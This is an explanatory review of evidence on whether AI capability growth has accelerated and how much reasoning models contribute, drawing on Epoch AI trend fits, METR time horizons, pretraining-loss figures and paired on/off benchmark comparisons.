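Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether AI progress has sped up since 2023, using four measures. One is the ECI. Another is the logarithm of each model's time horizon, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Taking the logarithm turns steady doubling into a straight line. Epoch AI built the other two itself, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for machine-learning problems.

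Epoch AI's mathematics index estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If aⱼ is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. Epoch AI then rescaled the abilities to match the ECI. This method puts models that took different tests on one scale, but the size of a point depends on the formula. A trend that is straight on this scale could be curved on another.

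Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | A constant rate of progress |
| Two lines | Separate a and b for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new rate or both |
| Line with at most one break | Slope may change at a date that the data determine | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
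| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | A rate that grows by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit as t approaches t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past scores closely and still predict new ones badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Its main criterion was the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) over the following six months.

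Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's broad conclusions were the same whether it used only record-setting models, the main numbered releases from three companies, or the best score available on each day.

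The advantage of the two lines was not decisive, because on each individual measure several of the accelerating curves also predicted well. Epoch AI therefore could not determine a precise growth rate. It also called the split between the groups "not a perfectly clean dichotomy", because inference compute, reinforcement learning and the use of reasoning tokens all increased within the same few months. Cross-validation also does not remove the effect of hindsight. Epoch AI chose the split knowing that reasoning models had arrived in 2024, but a forecaster in June of that year would have had no reason to draw a second line.

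On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions, with no sign of acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setup that Epoch AI thinks recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Reasoning models can write traces on this benchmark too, so if traces alone had caused the acceleration elsewhere, it would probably appear here. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real change of pace could easily go undetected.

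The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems could explain this pattern, but so could the effect of written steps, which Sprague and colleagues found to help mainly with mathematics and symbolic tasks.

### Fourteen points a year against six

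In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the comparison, using only the ECI. The best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year up to February 2025. Epoch AI calculated these rates from the 13 reasoning and 10 non-reasoning models that set records in their groups.

These are the heights of the two lines at the start and end of the five and a half months in which the groups overlapped:

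| Date | Reasoning line | Non-reasoning line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 137.30 | 132.61 | 4.69 |
| 27 February 2025 | 143.82 | 135.55 | 8.27 |

The gap was about 4.7 points when the first reasoning models appeared, and the difference in slope added another 3.6, so the initial jump accounts for more than half of the gap at the end of the period. If the non-reasoning line had continued at the same rate, the gap would have reached about 18 points by June 2026, but the non-reasoning group has no later models to check this against.

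The lines describe the best models in each group, and individual models can differ from them. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, higher than o1-mini (136.6), Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (136.2) and o1-preview (135.8). These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, since the 90% interval is 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5 and 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini.

The rate of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, the first model on the non-reasoning line. It scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4.5 then reached 137.6 within another year, so nearly all of the non-reasoning group's progress came in its last 12 months.

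A line through the nine models after GPT-4 rises by 10.8 points a year. Reasoning models improved about 1.3 times as fast as this line, rather than 2.2 times. There is still a jump, with a gap of 4.9 points on 12 September 2024, but the gap grows to only 6.5 points by 27 February 2025. The rate for reasoning models depends less on its starting point. From o1 in December 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose by 13.4 points a year.

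There is no obvious reason to leave GPT-4 out. A slow year after a major release may be ordinary variation, and including GPT-4 gives a longer record of progress before reasoning models. But leaving it out changes the size of the jump much less than it changes the difference in slope.

Another way to limit the effect of release date is to compare all the models from the period when both groups had new releases. Epoch AI's data for those months include seven reasoning models and 25 non-reasoning ones. Of the 25, 23 scored below every reasoning model. The exceptions were GPT-4.5 and the February 2025 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beat o1-preview by 0.03 points. The groups still differed in other ways. All seven reasoning models came from four leading developers, while the non-reasoning group included models with as few as half a billion parameters.

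### When did progress speed up?

Dividing the models by label assumes that the change came with reasoning models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI let the data choose the date. It covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record on the ECI. Epoch AI fitted their scores with two straight segments that meet at a date τ:

y = a + bt + c · max(0, t − τ).

Epoch AI fitted a trend line whose slope could change at one breakpoint. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints and kept the one with the smallest total squared error, which was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

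Two segments will always fit at least as well as a single line, so Epoch AI also compared them on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Across 2,000 random samples from the data, two segments did better than the single line in 90% of samples on one criterion and about 80% on the other. The date of the speed-up was much less certain, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, but that interval ends more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview. On this evidence, progress sped up before the first reasoning model.

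Fits to METR's time horizons give different dates for when progress sped up. In repeated fits that each leave out a random fifth of the record-setting models, the median date is in late April 2024, and 95% of the dates fall before mid-May. But Epoch AI's fit to METR's data puts the change in October 2024, shortly after o1-preview, with an acceleration of 40%. Separate lines for models with and without a built-in chain of thought also fit the time horizons well, including those of models that set no record. So even though a trend that changes in April fits well, the change could still have come with reasoning models.

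The method may make the break look earlier than it was. The two segments have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September 2024, a continuous line has to start rising more steeply before then to reach the higher scores in time. For example, if the reasoning line in Epoch AI's September 2026 update is extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed.

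One data point may also have moved the date. The earlier analysis has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a record score of 132.3 dated 24 May 2024. Epoch AI's newer data list the May 2024 version at 127.2, which would not have been a record, and the September version at 132.7. If the earlier analysis paired the September version's score with the May date, it would have made progress in mid-2024 look faster than it was and moved the estimated break earlier.

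The newer data still show some evidence of an early start. The best score rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, a rate of about 11 points a year. That is well above the rate for 2023, though it is based on less than four months and only four models.

### Reinforcement learning before long traces

Progress could have sped up before o1 if developers had already increased reinforcement learning on checkable problems, such as programming tasks, without yet training models to write long traces. DeepSeek published GRPO, the algorithm it later used for R1, in 2024, so methods suited to such problems were spreading at about the time of the speedup. Reinforcement learning in general is too old to explain the change, since OpenAI had already used it, with rewards based on human preferences, for InstructGPT, released in 2022.

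Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this explanation. Epoch AI lists METR's time horizon estimates as 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29.6 minutes, longer than o1-preview's 22.2 minutes, although it wrote no separate reasoning trace. These estimates are very uncertain, with intervals of 14 to 59 minutes for the October version and 12 to 41 minutes for o1-preview. Reinforcement learning's role is also a guess, because Anthropic has disclosed little about how it trained the model.

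In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread still being updated in late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) compares companies separately and argues that the acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. These began to improve about twice as fast and took over the frontier, so the overall trend followed them. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this account, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later.

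Epoch AI's September data show broadly the same timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until June 2026. The company released its first model with extended thinking in February 2025, during the slower period. That model scored 7.5 points above its predecessor, a sizeable gain, but the lasting change in pace came months later, when Anthropic's new models already counted as reasoning models.

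The later acceleration may have another cause. As nostalgebraist notes, many people attribute it to coding agents that help Anthropic develop its models. If they are right, the two accelerations look similar but have different causes. Otherwise, the amount of reinforcement learning would predict a company's progress better than whether its models write a trace.

Reinforcement learning is therefore a plausible cause of the acceleration, but the evidence that it had an effect before models wrote long reasoning traces is weak. That evidence rests mainly on an uncertain date and a few models whose training is largely secret. Even if reinforcement learning started the acceleration, long traces may have added to it, since developers also used reinforcement learning to make models write them.

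### Five changes at once

Models in the two groups differ in at least five ways that could affect their scores:

- how much reinforcement learning they received
- how much inference compute they used during the test
- whether they wrote a reasoning trace
- which base model they started from
- when they came out

The entry names in Epoch AI's earlier data reflect differences in inference compute. Entries such as "o1 (high)", "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)" and "GPT-5.2 (xhigh)" used settings that allow a lot of reasoning, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had no such settings. A comparison between these models measures the combined effect of a large reasoning budget and different training.

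Release date stands in for everything else that improved over time, including developers' experience with the kinds of problems in benchmarks.

Developers have recently published figures that help with the fourth difference, the base model. The measure is pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.

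Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's September data put the scores at about 129 and 147. Because the base models predicted text about equally well, a difference in pretraining is unlikely to explain the gap of around 20 points. Lorica attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. But o3 also used more inference compute and came out 11 months after GPT-4o, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

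Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, while its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126 to 153. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the exception. Its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, which scores 21 points higher on the ECI.

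The loss figures have weaknesses too. OpenAI measured them on a small set of held-out text, and Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token is hard to compare when tokens differ in length, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this.

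If the figures are roughly right, better base models explain little of the difference between OpenAI's reasoning and non-reasoning models. That leaves reinforcement learning, traces and inference compute, which are much harder to separate because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long trace, and writing the trace takes inference compute. An evaluator who sees only the label and the final score cannot tell how much each contributed.

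### When every frontier model has the label

The label can explain differences in scores only if some models have it and others do not. Suppose that a model's score is

a + bR + ct + e,

where R is 1 for a reasoning model and 0 for any other, t is the release date and e covers everything else. Among reasoning models, R is always 1, so the formula becomes (a + b) + ct + e. The effect of the label, b, is now part of the constant. No amount of data from these models alone can separate it from a, and it cannot explain why one of them scores higher than another.

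Every model on the ECI frontier since early 2025 is in this position. Scores on Epoch AI's line for reasoning models rose by 24.7 points between September 2024 and June 2026, more than five times the initial gap between the two groups' lines. Because all of that increase occurred among reasoning models, changes within that group must have caused it.

METR's Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models released since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's flagship models were reasoning models both before and after the change, so the reasoning-model category cannot explain the acceleration. The figures are also for the base models, before reinforcement learning taught them to reason.

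LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the break was partly a recovery from an unusually flat period. The cause would still be a change in pretraining, which a comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models would miss.

The ECI shows no matching acceleration in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a METR research note that offers a hypothesis to explain this. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in the quality of their base model, and the balance between the two may have changed over time. Better use of tokens could raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss, as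 seems to have happened at OpenAI before 2026.

If the hypothesis is right, progress may have stayed at 14 points a year while its main cause changed from better use of long outputs to better base models. A straight line through the reasoning group would look the same with or without that change. However, the evidence comes mainly from OpenAI. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and the two companies' figures come from different texts and are not directly comparable.

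### Reasoning models and Japanese riddles

Some evaluators compare the groups on a single test instead of over time. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 201 Japanese children's riddles to 38 models released between 2023 and 2025. The riddles rely on wordplay, such as puns, numbers that sound like words, and written characters the solver must take apart. They mainly compared 16 non-reasoning models with 19 reasoning models.

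Reasoning models answered 19.25% of the riddles correctly and non-reasoning models 9.42%. On a subset of 120 riddles, the human average was 52.9%, compared with 17.6% for reasoning models and 7.6% for non-reasoning models. GPT-5 was the only model close to the human average.

The odds of a correct answer are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. They were 0.1925/0.8075, or about 0.238, for reasoning models and 0.0942/0.9058, or about 0.104, for non-reasoning models. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.29, with a reported 95% confidence interval of 1.99 to 2.64.

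That interval is probably too narrow. It matches the result of treating all 7,035 answers (35 models answering 201 riddles each) as independent. But answers from the same model are related, because a strong model tends to do well on many riddles. The comparison is based on only 35 models, whose scores vary widely, so a different selection of models could produce a noticeably different ratio.

The prompt also put non-reasoning models at a disadvantage. It required every model to write only the answer and stated that any unnecessary explanation would make the response incorrect. A reasoning model could still work through the riddle in its separate trace, but a non-reasoning model had nowhere to write out its steps. In a smaller follow-up experiment, adding examples with reasoning to the prompt raised the accuracy of all four models tested, significantly for two of them. Some of the gap in the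 main experiment may therefore come from not letting models write out their reasoning in the response.

Reasoning models sometimes gave a wrong response after a trace that contained the correct answer. This happened in between 5% and 39% of wrong responses from the four models whose traces Mizumoto and colleagues could analyse, including 48 of 122 wrong responses from xAI's Grok 4. The count relied on exact text matches, so it may have missed correct ideas worded differently or included answers that the model mentioned only in passing.

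Newer models tended to score higher on the riddles, but the number of parameters did not predict accuracy. GPT-5 was the newest model and the most accurate. The odds ratio of 2.29 follows from the two groups' average accuracies, without any adjustment for release date. If the reasoning models were newer on average, part of their advantage may come from other improvements made between 2023 and 2025.

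## Comparing the same model with and without reasoning

Testing a hybrid model with reasoning on and then off keeps the base model, training and release date the same. The reasoning trace and inference compute still differ, and often the temperature and token limit do too. Some developers instead release two models post-trained from the same base, one that writes a trace and one that answers directly. These models also differ in training, so a difference in their scores has more possible causes than a difference between a hybrid model's two modes. Both kinds of comparison still remove most of the differences between a group of reasoning models and a group of non-reasoning models.

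### What the off switch leaves in place

Reasoning training changes a model's weights, and those changes remain when a user turns reasoning off. Suppose a model scores 40% before reasoning training, and afterward scores 50% with reasoning off and 70% with it on. The training and the reasoning trace together added 30 points, but an on/off test shows a gain of only 20. Training could also make direct answers worse. If the trained model scored 35% with reasoning off and still scored 70% with it on, the test would show a gain of 35 points, which is more than the total improvement of 30.

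Ma, He and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* that reasoning training helps even when the model skips its reasoning trace. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces. To skip the trace, they began each response with a closed reasoning block that contained only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to a written solution. It still did significantly better on the AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, than Qwen-32B-Instruct, a chat model with the same architecture but not built for long reasoning. An evaluator who used the model without its trace as a stand-in for one without reasoning training would have set the baseline too high.

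Switching reasoning off may also fail to stop it. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that often kept reasoning after being explicitly told to skip to the final answer. Some closed this extra reasoning with a second end marker and others did not, so a program that searched for the marker would miss part of it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

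A gain of 10 points may be large on one benchmark and small on another. In 2025, Epoch AI put the gains from reasoning on a common scale by converting them into training compute. It estimated how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and called this ratio the compute-equivalent gain.

Epoch AI first fitted an S-shaped curve, f, that gives the benchmark score of one family of models as a function of pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, s_R, and divided this by the compute of the non-reasoning model, C_N:

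gain = f⁻¹(s_R) / C_N.

Suppose every tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer. If reasoning raises a model's score from 50% (odds of 1) to 75% (odds of 3), it has the same effect as ten times the compute, which is a gain of 10. The same gain raises a score of 90% (odds of 9) only to 96.4% (odds of 27). A small error in a high score can therefore change the estimated gain severalfold.

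For o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much pretraining compute. Epoch AI repeated the calculation with other versions of o1, with o3, and with two mathematics benchmarks, and its estimates ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. A little extra training, combined with long reasoning traces during the test, therefore improved scores roughly as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

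Epoch AI used Claude models to roughly separate the effect of reasoning training from that of the reasoning traces. Anthropic had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch AI treated it as the October 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. On that assumption, the change from 3.5 to 3.7 with reasoning off measures the effect of the training, and the change from turning reasoning on measures the effect of the extra thinking time. The two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 times for each.

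Even with reasoning off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gain credited to training partly reflects extra inference compute. Extended thinking then multiplied the token count by 10 to 20, depending on the amount of reasoning. Larger reasoning budgets tended to give larger gains, so a different budget would have changed how much of the improvement was credited to training and how much to reasoning.

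Epoch AI called several parts of the method "quite suspicious". Only Anthropic knows whether 3.7 Sonnet is really 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, and OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Epoch AI had few models to fit the curves to, and some benchmark questions may have been in the training data. The curves also ignore improvements in pretraining methods, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. Epoch AI still considered the results fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks. The results support an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, and only for mathematics and science questions.

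The gain also varied between benchmarks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 tokens, it was four times as large on a mock version of the AIME as on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI averaged the scores of all its pairs, reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of benchmarks and more than five points on most of the others. Reasoning models barely stood out on a test of creative writing and on one that involved guessing where a photograph was taken.

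### Two pairs on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Alibaba released instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, so release date cannot explain the difference in their scores. Epoch AI gives the instruct version an ECI score of 139.0 (90% interval 135.4 to 141.0) and the thinking version 144.8 (142.7 to 147.6). The intervals do not overlap. The two versions are the same size and presumably share a base model, but Alibaba trained them separately after that.

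The 5.7-point gap is about half the distance between Epoch AI's trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models in July 2025, assuming the non-reasoning line continued at its earlier rate. One pair from one developer cannot establish how much of the wider gap comes from reasoning, but it suggests that comparing the two groups of models may overstate reasoning's effect.

DeepSeek's models show that the measured benefit of reasoning depends on which non-reasoning model is used for comparison. R1 scored 139.7, which is 6.6 points above the original V3 but only 2.6 points above the March 2025 update of V3, which scored 137.1. The intervals for R1 and the updated V3 overlap. The original V3 is not a clean baseline either because, as Epoch AI pointed out, DeepSeek had partly distilled it from an earlier version of R1, itself a reasoning model.

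### Korean licensing exams, subject by subject

A single average can hide large differences between subjects. KMMLU-Pro, one of the two benchmarks that Hong and colleagues built, has 2,822 questions from licensing exams for 14 Korean professions. These are some of the scores for three of their 11 pairs, as percentages:

| Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on | Qwen3-235B, off | Qwen3-235B, on | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
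|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant | 68.3 | 78.9 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 50.0 | 66.8 |
| Customs broker | 67.9 | 75.5 | 52.8 | 61.6 | 47.8 | 69.2 |
| Lawyer | 53.3 | 56.0 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| Judicial scrivener | 55.6 | 50.0 | 38.4 | 43.4 | 38.9 | 45.5 |
| Physician | 93.3 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 92.7 |
| All 14 exams | 74.5 | 77.7 | 62.1 | 68.2 | 60.8 | 71.3 |

Reasoning helped most on the accountancy exam, which involves a lot of calculation and where nine of the 11 pairs improved significantly. Only one pair improved significantly on the exam for lawyers, and only one on the exam for judicial scriveners, who prepare legal documents. Those exams depend heavily on knowledge of Korean law, and reasoning cannot supply a rule that the model never learned. When Hong and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B larger reasoning budgets, overall scores rose, but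 scores on the scrivener exam hardly changed.

Each exam is small, so results from any single exam should be read cautiously. Claude's drop on the scrivener exam is 11 of 198 questions, which could easily be chance. The significance test also treated the two modes as if they had answered different questions. A test that compared their answers question by question could have detected smaller effects.

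The models without a reasoning trace were also told to think step by step, so the table compares ordinary written steps with a trained trace. The gaps would probably be larger if those models had answered directly. The default prompt was in Korean. Some reasoning models did worse with it, so Hong and colleagues also tried English for those models and reported the better result. This added 1.2 points to Qwen3-235B's overall score with reasoning and 0.7 to R1's, which is little compared with gaps of 6.1 and 10.6 points.

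### When the reasoning version scores lower

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 short inferences and asked whether the conclusion followed. For some of them, formal logic and everyday judgement give different answers. Most people would infer "It might be raining" from "It might be raining or snowing", although standard logic does not allow it. Standard logic does allow the inference from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "If 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", but most people would reject it.

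The thinking and instruct versions of two models allow a controlled comparison. The models are OLMo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and a smaller Qwen3. Ozeki and colleagues state that both versions of each model share a base model. When describing the experiment, they list the thinking version of Qwen3 at 80 billion parameters and the instruct version at 30 billion, which could not share a base. But they list both at 30 billion in their results, so the 80 billion figure is probably a mistake.

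The instruct versions received an instruction to reason step by step. This is how often each model gave the everyday answer, in percent:

| Type of inference | OLMo thinking | OLMo instruct | Qwen3 thinking | Qwen3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and everyday judgement both accept it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only logic accepts it | 22.5 | 42.5 | 2.5 | 66.7 |
| Only everyday judgement accepts it | 34.6 | 47.9 | 40.0 | 55.4 |
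| Both reject it | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.0 |

Over all 200 inferences, the thinking version of Qwen3 scored 56.5% and the instruct version scored 74.5%. If the answer key followed formal logic instead, the thinking version would score about 83% and the instruct version about 58%. Reasoning training can therefore appear to have helped or hurt on the same responses, depending on the answer key.

The models also seem to differ more in which standard they apply by default than in what they can do. When told to use strict formal logic, the instruct versions did so almost as consistently as the thinking versions. When told to answer as people naturally would, the thinking version of OLMo gave more everyday answers than the instruct version, but the thinking version of Qwen3 gave fewer. The labels for everyday answers came from patterns discussed in logic and linguistics, and Ozeki and colleagues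 had not yet checked them against the judgements of many people.

### Giving both modes the same number of tokens

An on/off comparison usually gives one mode many more tokens than the other. Ma and colleagues removed this difference with budget forcing. When a response reached its token budget, their program inserted the words "Final Answer:", so the model had to answer immediately.

With about 700 tokens per problem, the model solved 51.3% of the problems from the 2023 AMC, a mathematics competition, when it skipped the reasoning trace and 28.9% when it wrote one. Skipping the trace generally remained better up to about 3,000 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, writing a trace was better if the model had one attempt at each problem, but skipping it was still better with two or more attempts.

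The score at 700 tokens is low partly because the model had learned from R1's long traces, and the budget would often have cut it off in the middle of one. A model trained to write short traces might do much better with the same budget. The model also wrote out a solution in both modes, so this is not a comparison of reasoning with no reasoning. On LiveCodeBench, skipping the trace hardly reduced the number of tokens, and including it gave better results even on a small budget.

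With no token limit, the model used between a fifth and half as many tokens when it skipped the reasoning trace. Its accuracy with one attempt was lower on most benchmarks, but about the same on two sets of formal mathematical proofs. The comparison changes again when waiting time is matched instead of tokens. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, Ma and colleagues had the model write several solutions in parallel without traces, then chose one based on the model's confidence. This was more accurate than a single long trace and took about a ninth of the time.

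The value of a reasoning trace also depends on the difficulty of the problem. *AdaptThink* (2025) describes a pilot test on 500 MATH problems spanning five levels of difficulty. The trace helped notably only on the challenging problems, and skipping it on simple ones could save compute and improve accuracy.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. It used pass@k and gave both sides the same total number of tokens, so the models without reasoning could make many short attempts. The two sides did about equally well on problems from MATH, but the reasoning models led on the 2024 AIME and led by more on the 2025 AIME. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, so harder problems probably don't explain the wider gap. The researchers suspected that models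 had seen some of the older problems in training.

They therefore turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. On easy puzzles, models that wrote no reasoning trace did as well as or better than reasoning models, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which reasoning models failed, those models began to write shorter traces, although most were well below the limit of 64,000 tokens.

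Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment's design caused much of this collapse. At roughly 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, exceeding the limit. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three also had no solution under the rules, but Shojaee and colleagues counted every such case as a failure.

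Neither point explains the whole collapse. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, far below the token limit, and suggests that the models cut their answers short to avoid very long lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

A long list of moves is hard to write out without a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks requires 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. If a model had a 99.9% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would complete the list without an error only about 8% of the time. This would also explain why giving models the solution method in the prompt did not help. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials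 for a firm result. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the test shows that the models knew the method, which they may have memorised.

The dispute is mostly about the hardest puzzles, where the model scored zero both with and without reasoning, so the comparison provides no evidence about reasoning. The easy and medium puzzles had solutions, and the model was well below the limit on them. The reply therefore does little to undermine the finding that reasoning helps at medium difficulty and may not help on easy problems.

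### Time horizons without written steps

Token budgets can also go all the way to zero, as in the tests by Ward and colleagues in which models had to answer without writing any reasoning first. To find each model's time horizon, such as the three minutes for GPT-5.5, they fitted a curve of the form

P(success) = σ(a − b log t),

where t is the time a person needs for the question. The time horizon is the t at which this probability is one half, or e^(a/b) with natural logarithms.

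METR's earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found that the horizon doubled every 182 days, compared with every 373 days without written reasoning. At these rates, the horizon grows about fourfold each year with written reasoning and about twofold without it. Ward and colleagues report that the two trends diverge after GPT-4. They attribute this to written reasoning, which they think accounts for most of the progress since then.

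The measurements suggest that models have improved at answering directly, and have improved faster when they could write out their reasoning. When Ward and colleagues analysed subjects separately, the doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days, all longer than METR's figure. The baseline set by models with reasoning switched off therefore changes over time.

The difference between 373 and 182 days does not isolate the effect of written steps. METR's tasks were software projects in which the model could use tools and take many actions, while most of the questions without written steps needed only an answer. The models and the estimates of human working time also differed. The 95% interval for the 373-day estimate, 167 to 691 days, includes 182. Requiring an immediate answer from a model trained to reason first may also lower its score, which would make recent progress look slower than it was.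 A stricter test would give the same models the same tasks with and without written steps.

### Reporting a score against tokens

Readers can only judge a comparison between modes if they know how each score came about. A benchmark report should state:

- **Weights.** The exact release, since V3 gained four ECI points in one update, and whether the models in a pair share a base.
- **Setting.** The mode, budget or effort level, and whether "off" really stopped the reasoning.
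- **Tokens used.** The average per question, with hidden reasoning tokens included.
- **Token limit.** The maximum length and the share of responses that reached it.
- **Prompt.** The full text, including any instruction to write steps or to leave them out.

Evaluators should also report the number of runs in each mode. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested three model families with and without reasoning on nested sentences like the one in its title. It averaged ten runs without reasoning but used only one with reasoning, because of the cost. Reasoning improved accuracy, but the single-run scores contain more random error.

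A single score for each mode doesn't show how performance changes with the amount of reasoning. Evaluators can measure this by testing a model at several settings and plotting its score against the average number of tokens used. Artificial Analysis' scores of 13, 21 and 23 for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 would make three points on such a curve.

Here is an invented example with two models, A and B, each tested at three settings:

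| Average tokens per question | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52 | 40 |
| 4,000 | 58 | 57 |
| 16,000 | 61 | 70 |

A leaderboard that lists each model's best score would rank B first, 70 to 61, but A leads by 12 points at 1,000 tokens. If the scores change steadily with each doubling in tokens, the curves cross at about 4,600 tokens, so A is better below that point and B is better above it.

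Different token prices can move the crossing point. If B's tokens cost four times as much as A's, 4,000 tokens from B cost the same as 16,000 from A. At that cost, A scores 61% and B scores 57%.
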